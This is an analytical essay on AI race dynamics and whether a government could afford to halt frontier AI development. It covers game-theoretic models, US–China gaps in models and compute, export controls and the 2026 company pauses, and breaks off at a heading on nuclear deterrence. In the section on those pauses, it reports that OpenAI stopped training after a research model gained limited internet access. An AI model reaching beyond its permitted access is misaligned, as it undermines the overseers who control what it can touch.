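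A government may believe that its share is negative. If it thinks its own developers are more careful than its rival's, stopping would, in its view, leave the decisive step to the more dangerous project. Tan calls this incentive to race a "saviour premium" and sets it equal to D times the difference between the two chances of success. If D = 10 and a government gives itself a 90% chance of building an aligned system and its rival 80%, the premium adds 1 to the value of going first, as much as the entire prize in the worked game. Such a government races harder the more it fears a catastrophe. If both governments think they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong, but the belief makes both race harder.

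### The first model of the race

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

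A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, but its AI is more likely to fail if it wins. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), where s is the safety level, μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is only 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. A higher μ also lowers the risk.

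Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk of disaster can rise when teams learn one another's capabilities. The leading team can then set its precautions according to the size of its lead, taking more risk when the lead is narrow. It takes just enough risk that the second team would gain nothing by taking even more. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to the maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = 1, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.

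This complicates the common view that more openness between rivals makes a race safer. A government that learns its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to keep going, and one that learns its rival is far behind can stop at less risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later studied races between states and found that information about capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. For instance, states that discover they are far apart compete less. Neither model covers inspections that would let a state verify a halt. Such inspections may end a race by showing a state that its rival has stopped, even though learning how strong the rival is may intensify it.

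The 2013 model can't show when a government should halt, because even a team that takes complete precautions keeps building and may win. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a hated rival. At e = 1 both are worth 0, so a team that expects to lose would be no worse off after a disaster. Later models drop this restriction.

### Four outcomes when one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues build on Armstrong's framework but let catastrophe be worse than defeat, and ask when each of two states would rather pause than race. Four quantities decide the answer:

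- The capability gap measures how far one state is ahead, combining compute, research progress and economic size. At zero the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, plays the part of enmity. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, has the same meaning as in the worked game.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less the outcome depends on who is ahead.

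A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes none, but it loses speed. It can still win in the formulas, so a pause here resembles a temporary stop more than a permanent halt. If the states are level and σ = 0.1, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning.

The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while median forecasts of extinction are often about 5%. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. The surveys also asked about AI in general, so using the answers as the risk from one state's decision to race requires a further assumption.

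The four possible outcomes have names. In "safe harmony" both states find it rational to pause. In "preemption" both race, even if they expect it to end badly. "Trust" is the trust game. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. Using the formulas in the paper's appendix, one can work out where a state changes its mind when the two are level:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is above |
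|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The top row resembles the worked game. The states race below 1.6, need trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause above 8.9. Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, with the same uncertainty, reduces both thresholds because losing is less harmful. (The paper's text cites the wrong pair of charts for this comparison, but its formulas confirm the effect.) Doubling the uncertainty has a much larger effect on the willingness to pause alone, because racing then gives less of an advantage and a state that pauses against a racing rival still has a 32% chance of winning.

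#### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

A capability gap changes the two states' incentives in opposite directions. In this model, racing against a state that pauses gives the same boost as a capability gap of 0.15. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still has a 62% chance of winning. It is therefore willing to pause alone once C exceeds about 1.4, compared with 8.9 when the states are level. The laggard would almost certainly lose if both paused, so it keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6.

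Between those two values the outcome is subversion. The leader knows that the laggard is still racing but pauses anyway, because it would rather run some risk of defeat than raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6% to 15% by racing too. This is the model's clearest case of a rational lone pause, and the country with more to lose has the advantage. However, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

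In the worked game, where a state that halts is certain to finish second, a lead makes a state less willing to halt alone. A home state with an 80% chance of beating its rival when both race has more to give up than one with a 50% chance, and it halts alone only if C is above 10.7. Being ahead makes stopping easier only if the leader can stop for long enough to reduce the danger and still finish first.

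#### How far the result can be trusted

In the formulas, the 15% is both the danger of racing and the speed that a state gains by neglecting safety. If the figure is 30%, level rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 keep to a joint pause once C exceeds 0.6, but a state pauses alone only once C exceeds about 21. Greater danger makes a lone pause less attractive because it comes with a greater speed gain for the rival. In reality, a project might be dangerous without being any faster, for example because its developers do not understand their system. A lone pause would then be more attractive than in these calculations.

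Roussel and colleagues also argue that C, as governments perceive it, is rising. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a pause, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. These show growing concern, but none of them shows how bad a government thinks losing control would be relative to the benefit of winning. A government might set up a safety institute even if its C were well below 1.6. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, the team concedes that it hasn't shown that C has crossed the threshold, and that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

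### What a single, simultaneous choice leaves out

All of these thresholds come from games in which two states choose once, without seeing what the other does. A real halt would be visible to some extent, and the rival could respond. Suppose the home state in the worked game moves first, and the rival sees that it has halted and expects the halt to last. The rival then gets 0.6 from halting and 0.9 − 0.1C from continuing, so it halts once C exceeds 3. A home government that foresees this can stop first once C exceeds 3, rather than 6.6, because it expects a joint halt.

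This works only if the rival also puts C above 3. The two governments may disagree about the danger, although they share the same view of it in all the models above. If the rival's C is 2, it keeps racing, and the higher threshold applies to the home government again. The first premise of the argument against a halt, that the rival would continue, therefore depends partly on how the rival's leaders judge the danger.

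*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology side by side until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone, so a firm that stops while an equally advanced rival continues does not directly reduce it. But if each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the point where a firm would no longer want to advance even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows the other will notice and will have reason to follow. In this model, stopping can therefore be worthwhile purely because of the rival's response, even when it removes no risk directly.

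The result weakens if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped. When detection is very slow, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. When it is fast but not immediate, they eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. The firms also need to trust each other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies and suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. States can hide projects that a company would have to show its customers, so slow detection may be more realistic for them.

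Repeated choices can also help sustain cooperation. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, both countries gain from ordinary progress in AI. If countries commit to one pace throughout, the careful pace can be stable even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that its gains before AGI arrives exceed those from accelerating alone by enough. With the earlier figures and an expected cost of 0.1, the extra gains must exceed 0.1 per round if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, but only about 0.01 if the chance is 10%. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is near.

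Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Adding sudden weapons breakthroughs and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable, although cumulative risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

A two-player model also leaves out the competition between companies within each country. In Gan's model, each lab has a stronger incentive to race when there are more labs. A government that halts one developer and lets its domestic competitors continue may remove little risk, whereas a national halt removes the risk that all of them contribute. Roussel and colleagues note that governments are not single players either. A US administration faces an election every four years and may give more weight to staying in office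 than to a danger that arrives later. Their model also ends the race when one state wins, but a state that finishes second could still build a dangerous system.

Governments can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can choose any speed from a full stop to a full race and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what is safe. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study strategies in which each firm responds only to the current position. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing can last, and at high levels only pacing can.

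Two rival firms can both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing, if racing is risky enough. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both race and by 10% when both keep pace. Pacing is then better for both if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less by waiting for it. Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead in capability before its rival can respond.

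When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the other always races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It lets its rival gain ground because it can restart at any time. A government that can restart its project risks less by stopping than one that halts for good, as long as it restarts before its rival passes it.

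## How much of a lead a halt would cost

How long a government can halt its AI project before a rival overtakes it depends on which lead it wants to protect. People who compare the United States and China often confuse three leads: how many months ahead one country's models are, how much more compute it has, and how widely its companies and armed forces use AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, treats these separately. It puts America ahead in compute and models and predicts that China will do best in applications. A halt starts to shrink a lead in models immediately but leaves the other two largely intact at first.

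### Months of model progress

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index.

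A lead measured in months depends on how fast models are improving, though. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. They would take four months only if the top score rose by 24 points a year, as it seems to have done recently. GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. When progress speeds up, the same difference in ability amounts to fewer months, so China can appear to catch up without its models getting any closer. A halt also gives up more of the lead, because a rival that keeps up the faster pace gains 12 points in six months, rather than 7 points.

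Estimates of the lead diverged in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the model-ranking site Arena, thought Chinese open models might now be only two or three months behind instead of six to nine. That same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead over its Chinese competitors at six to 12 months. The Chinese news site Guancha relayed both remarks in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

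Analysts disagree partly because they measure the gap differently. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. Comparing it with the American model that scored just above it gives a different gap in months than comparing it with the one just below. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

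News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7% in April, from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. The last two reports each called their figure a record low, although Stanford's was lower than either, so the percentages probably come from different tests. Converting them into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. On a test where most good models score near the maximum, a small difference in score may hide a large difference in ability.

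The gap may be wider in the skills that matter most for security. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by the American and British governments' AI testing institutes, includes a test of whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known vulnerability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. A model that is behind can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues reported that by November the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had hacked six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each, by working out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

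### Compute

America's lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Its researchers worked from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

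Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute vary partly because analysts count different things. Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centers, and smugglers bring others into China, so a count by country of delivery understates what Chinese developers can use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. It projects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027 if export controls are not enforced more strictly.

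One can also express this lead in years. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would take 1.6 years to grow sevenfold and 1.8 years to grow ninefold. America's compute lead is therefore more than twice as long as its average lead in models. A halt to training would not directly shrink the compute lead, though companies might order fewer chips if they expected the halt to last.

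RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that a country far behind in compute can still train a competitive model, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. The country then has less compute left to run the model for users or to experiment with other approaches.

### Use in the economy and the armed forces

A strong model adds little to a country's power until companies, agencies and armed forces learn to use it. *2028*, Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China, argues that a government could field a new military capability in weeks, and that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes both points in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied more than ten general-purpose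 technologies and found that all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. China also has what Ding calls a "diffusion deficit". Its businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate.

Cloud computing is only a rough guide to AI use, and other signs favor China. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index puts China ahead in robots, and the Astral Codex Ten essay cites China's record in advanced manufacturing, solar power and high-speed rail. This evidence does not show that either country has a clear lead in using AI.

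If Ding is right, most organizations have yet to make full use of existing models, and they could work on that during a halt in training. A few months' lead in models would then matter less than it seems. Computer security may be an exception, because software can spread almost as soon as it works. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Claude Mythos than in all of 2025.

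### The catch-up formula

The lead in models is the one a halt would cost most directly. A simple formula gives what would remain:

lead after the halt = L − rT

A leader that starts L months ahead and halts for T months keeps a lead of L − rT months, where r is the number of months of the leader's earlier progress that the rival covers in each month of the halt. With the average lead of seven months and a six-month halt, the leader keeps one month if r = 1 and four months if r = 0.5. It loses the whole lead once the halt reaches L/r months, which is seven months at r = 1 and 14 at r = 0.5.

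The table gives the lead left after a six-month halt. The starting leads are the midpoint of Stoica's estimate and Epoch AI's lowest, average and highest figures. A minus sign means the rival has moved ahead.

| Lead at the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | −0.5 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| 4 months | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| 7 months | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 14 months | 11 | 8 | 5 |

A government may go wrong simply by misjudging its lead. If it halts for six months believing it is seven months ahead, but its lead is only four months, it will restart two months behind rather than one month ahead as it expected.

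If the leader slows down instead of halting, the formula must also include its speed. A leader that continues at a fraction p of its normal speed keeps a lead of L − (r − p)T. For example, if it runs at half speed for six months while a rival runs at full speed, a seven-month lead shrinks to four months, whereas a complete halt would shrink it to one.

The formula gives the lead on the day training resumes. The gap may then widen or narrow, depending on how quickly the leader can resume progress. A new model takes months to train, but a country that kept installing chips during the halt would restart with more compute than it had when it stopped.

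### Whether the rival would slow down too

If the leader halts, a rival that has been learning from it may slow down too. Epoch AI lists three ways for developers with little compute to keep up: they can improve their own algorithms and data faster, copy innovations from frontier developers, or use those developers' models. A common way to use another developer's model is distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The last two of the three ways depend on another developer being ahead.

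*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter article from the same summer, goes further and asks whether American restraint alone might be nearly as effective as global coordination. It acknowledges that this is speculation and suggests that the missing evidence is a measure of how much each foreign release owes to public American models.

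Since 2023, Chinese developers have stayed seven months behind American ones on average. One might expect them to have fallen steadily further behind if they had worked in isolation with a seventh or a tenth of America's compute. This is some evidence that they copy American work, but better algorithms would also explain it, and mtslive points out that American developers have adopted techniques that Chinese developers pioneered.

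Even a rival that depends on copying might not slow down at once, because when the halt begins it still has seven months of American progress to copy. Suppose it continues at r = 1 until it draws level, then drops to r = 0.5 because it has to do its own research. After a 12-month halt, it would be 2.5 months ahead. If it had slowed to r = 0.5 on the first day, it would still be a month behind. The lack of a frontier to copy may therefore limit how far the rival gets ahead without preventing it from catching up. To slow the rival sooner, the leader would have to restrict access to the models it already has, or at least protect those it has not released.

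r could also exceed 1. A rival whose models speed up its research might cover seven months of earlier American progress in less time than the Americans took. At r = 1.5, a seven-month lead lasts less than five months.

### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' real advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, rather than its short lead in models. Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety and examines how it would affect national security. Because of the compute advantage, Parrack thinks the United States could adopt measures such as a cap on the compute that companies use for frontier research without too much harm to its security.

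A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Since AI now does part of the research, more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. But some steps have to wait for others, so 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the research speed (close to the square root of 3.5), assuming the two developers' models are equally capable.

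An American developer could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research compute with about 29% of its own (1 divided by 3.5) and devote the rest to safety, security and customers. With 57%, it would have twice its counterpart's research compute and, by the same square-root rule, would work about 1.4 times as fast and extend its lead.

The other part covers the case where China's models become as good as America's. The United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, enough for several defenders against each Chinese attacker. Parrack calls this a minimum. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. That figure applies if the country as a whole matches China's research compute only once. If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would be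 14.

#### What would overturn the argument

The result holds even if some of the estimates behind it are fairly far off. If the national ratio is seven instead of nine and the advantage per developer shrinks in proportion, an American company still has 2.7 times the compute and about 1.6 times the speed. If extra compute helps research much less than Parrack assumes, the advantage shrinks but does not disappear.

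Parrack considers three objections: that China might pool its compute while America can't, that export controls might fail, and that America might lose its lead by accident. Pooling most directly threatens the estimate of research speed, because that estimate compares single companies. If the Chinese developer now has less than two sevenths of its country's compute, a project with all of it would have more than the leading American company. America would still have nine times as much in total, but competing companies would hold it. A government that halted or slowed all of these companies could also make them work together, though that would be a much larger intervention than a cap on research.

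Estimates of the lead made in the same week range from two months to 12, so it is easy to imagine America losing it by accident. Parrack's point about AI workers suggests America would have some protection, since it would keep its chips even if its models fell level with a rival's. It would have less protection if its models fell well behind, because better models can do the same work with less compute. If each year of progress cut the compute needed for a task to a third, a rival two years ahead would need only a ninth as much, enough to cancel a ninefold American advantage in compute.

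Theft could overturn the argument much faster. Parrack acknowledges that a lead means little if China can steal the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), and that American developers are not on course to protect them from a hostile state. Parrack sees this as a reason for pacing, which would give companies time to improve their security.

None of this applies directly to a halt. A company that has stopped training cannot turn its extra compute into faster progress, so its lead shrinks by r months every month, however many chips it has. It can still use that compute to run existing models and to catch up after a restart. The 1.9 figure still gives a rough idea of r. If a Chinese developer with nothing to copy works at 1/1.9 of the American speed, r would be about 0.53, and a seven-month lead would last 13 months. For the reason given above, r might not fall that low until China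 had caught up.

### Export controls as protection for the lead

Export controls limit how fast a rival can advance while the leader halts. Anthropic's May paper describes how America could lose its advantage even if it keeps racing, though the paper does not propose a halt. The company thinks Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centers, and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

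The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. If the United States closes these channels, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. If it doesn't, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China may gain more from them by adopting them faster. At r = 1, a six-month halt would reduce a 12-month lead to six months and a 24-month lead to 18. But the 12 to 24 months are Anthropic's judgment of what better policy might achieve. Its evidence about chips is more specific, citing an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If China depends so heavily on foreign chips, the controls could slow it down a lot.

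Other evidence confirms that many chips got through. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. Anthropic also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This was legal when Anthropic's paper appeared, because the controls covered sales but not remote use.

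In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap. It also required export licenses for five countries from which chips were likely to reach China. Rhodium Group estimated how the ratio of American to Chinese compute might develop under looser and stricter policies:

| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
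|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls, well enforced | 17 | 5 |

At a ratio of three, Parrack's argument about research would nearly fail. If the edge per developer fell in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, that edge would add less than 10% to research speed. Rhodium thinks policy will most likely fall between these extremes. Its estimates also show that strict controls can't guarantee a large lead, because the outcome depends heavily on how well China learns to make its own chips.

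Ding thinks controls could speed up China's development of advanced chips and lead suppliers to rearrange their business so that later controls have less effect. If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, these drawbacks grow and a temporary lead becomes less valuable. In Ding's view, Anthropic avoids this problem by assuming transformative AI will arrive within two years, a prediction people in the field have made repeatedly since at least 2017. Ding also rejects the choice between two scenarios and warns that tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

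Ding's criticism is stronger on how AI spreads than on how China keeps up. He mainly warns that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt American AI, and questions whether Anthropic should complain about copying after settling a book piracy case for $1.5 billion. Neither point shows that distillation contributes little to Chinese progress. Ding also allows that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it helps to improve itself, but he doubts that it will. When OpenAI had AI write all the code for a product, the three engineers on the project spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor output.

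If Anthropic is right about speed, a few months' lead is valuable, and a government considering a halt should protect it with controls before stopping. If Ding is right, losing those months would matter less, and the controls might do more harm than good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes combining slower development with continued export controls, and rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

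### What the company pauses of 2026 cost

Two American companies, one of them OpenAI, stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second stop, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In late September OpenAI also canceled the release of a new model over safety concerns. Canceling a release keeps a model from users and from anyone who wants to distill it, but does not in itself stop the company from training the next one.

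Anthropic's delay became public on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wanted time to secure the company's model weights and improve its alignment work, and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

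The pauses so far have had no visible effect on America's lead over China, but they were too small to test the formula. In November, after both of OpenAI's stops, Wang still put the lead at six to nine months, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's two stops lasted about 25 days in total, and the August one covered only part of its training. A loss of less than a month would be hard to detect in a gap that has varied between four and 14 months. Other American developers also carried on, so the country's best model could keep improving while OpenAI paused. Any effect of Anthropic's delay can only appear once the delayed model is due. If every American developer had waited six weeks and China had continued at r = 1, the United States would have lost about 1.4 months of its lead, a fifth of the average.

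Parrack instead concludes from OpenAI's troubles that a steadier pace might be no slower overall if it avoided setbacks like the failed training runs, forced pauses and canceled release, which delayed the company by weeks to months. The two stops alone amount to about 7% of a year. A company that avoided them could work 7% more slowly all year and make the same progress, and it could go somewhat slower still if it also avoided failed runs. This supports mild pacing, but a six-month halt would take far more time than the setbacks did.

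## What falling behind would mean for a state's security

American models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average, so a six-month halt could use up most of that lead. The third premise of the argument against a halt is that losing such a lead would seriously harm national security. How serious the harm would be depends on what a rival could do with better AI and how long it would stay ahead.

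### How a small lead could become a large one

The main reason to fear falling behind is that AI may speed up AI research. The gap between two countries could then widen even if one stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose the amount of research a developer's AI can do doubles every d months. A developer with a lead of L months then has AI that can do 2^(L/d) times as much research as its rival's. With a six-month lead, that is 1.4 times as much if doubling takes a year, four times if it takes three months, and 64 times if it takes one month. A government would therefore give up far more by halting just as progress accelerated than by halting for as long a few years earlier.

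People who want their country to race expect the leader to turn this gap into other kinds of power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs their reasoning before disputing it. In their view, large numbers of AI systems working together would automate most labor and speed up technological progress and economic growth, which would lead to military superiority. The leader could also exploit flaws in a rival's networks faster than the rival could repair them. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage.

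Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate rivals. If AI improves by many small steps, a developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it. A very fast feedback loop would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would hold the advantage.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, question whether AI self-improvement would compound for long. So far, each equal gain in performance has required multiplying computing power by about the same factor, so the computing power needed grows quickly, and progress may come to depend on chips, factories and electricity. They add that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. That would not reassure a state much if performance doubled every month, because the leader could do a great deal before rivals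 caught up.

### Races with and without a finish line

In *AI Race*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk when GPT-4 was still the leading model, Prasad and Welch argue for competing. They distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins permanently, regardless of who led along the way. Their example is settling the Moon, where dislodging the first colony would be much harder than founding it. An indefinite race has no finish line and any loss can be reversed, but a state is in danger for as long as it is behind. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany could each answer the other's new battleships with more of their own, so neither could win permanently, but Germany feared a British attack whenever the German navy was weaker.

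They consider AI an indefinite race, so their case for competing doesn't depend on any country gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They worry about what China might do during a brief period of strength. They borrow the term "temporal claustrophobia" from the historian Nick Mulder for the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to worsen. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their dependence on America would only grow. If China caught up in AI but expected to fall behind again, Xi Jinping might likewise think his chance to act against Taiwan was running out. On this reasoning, a temporary American halt could be dangerous because China would expect it to end.

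The argument assumes that China's leaders would expect equality in AI to improve their chances in a war soon enough to matter. Prasad and Welch's other historical example makes this less likely. They note that German and Japanese forces had better technology early in the Second World War but lost to the Allies' larger economies, whose car factories could make tanks and planes. This suggests that a country with strong industry can survive a period with worse technology. Prasad and Welch also make an exception for existential safety concerns that become "overwhelming", which might cover the warning signs that would lead a government to consider a halt.

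### From a better model to national power

A state can win the AI race for good only if a lead in models can become a permanent lead in power. For that to happen, the leader has to put its models to use, build things with them, overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent and keep the rival from copying the models.

#### Deployment

If two countries take equally long to put a new model to use, the leader's advantage in the field lasts as long as its lead in models. A seven-month lead disappears if the leader takes seven months longer than its rival to deploy. To make its lead decisive, the leader would have to do something irreversible while it was still ahead. This is easiest to imagine in cyberspace, because elsewhere armed forces usually have to test a system, train people and revise their plans before they can rely on it.

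#### Industry

Prasad and Welch fear that the gap between the American and Chinese economies could grow exponentially if China developed transformative AI first. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI raises one country's growth to 10% a year while the other continues at 3%. After five years, the first economy is 39% larger than the second. But if the second country adopts the same AI after one year, the gap stays at about 7%. An economic lead becomes decisive only if the rival goes without comparable AI for years.

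Military power also depends on physical production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view, based on earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength comes mainly from large numbers of important weapons such as drones. Robotics is improving comparatively slowly, so AI might design a better drone long before it could build a million of them. To turn its lead into military strength, the leading state would need AI that sped up manufacturing as much as research.

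#### Diffusion to rivals

A state can also lose its lead if rivals copy or steal its work. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader can hasten its rivals' progress just by showing what is possible. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but competitors learned that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Other leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few producers have stayed ahead because production requires expensive equipment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down.

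Theft could close a gap even faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of computer security, in which only the highest can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025. A country would need much better security, and would also have to prevent copying through public access, to keep a lead long enough for it to be decisive.

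If China passed the United States, America would benefit from diffusion in the same way, as long as Chinese developers kept releasing open-weight models. A government that thought it was close to dominating its rivals would have good reason to stop these releases, so a country planning a halt can't count on copying the new leader.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

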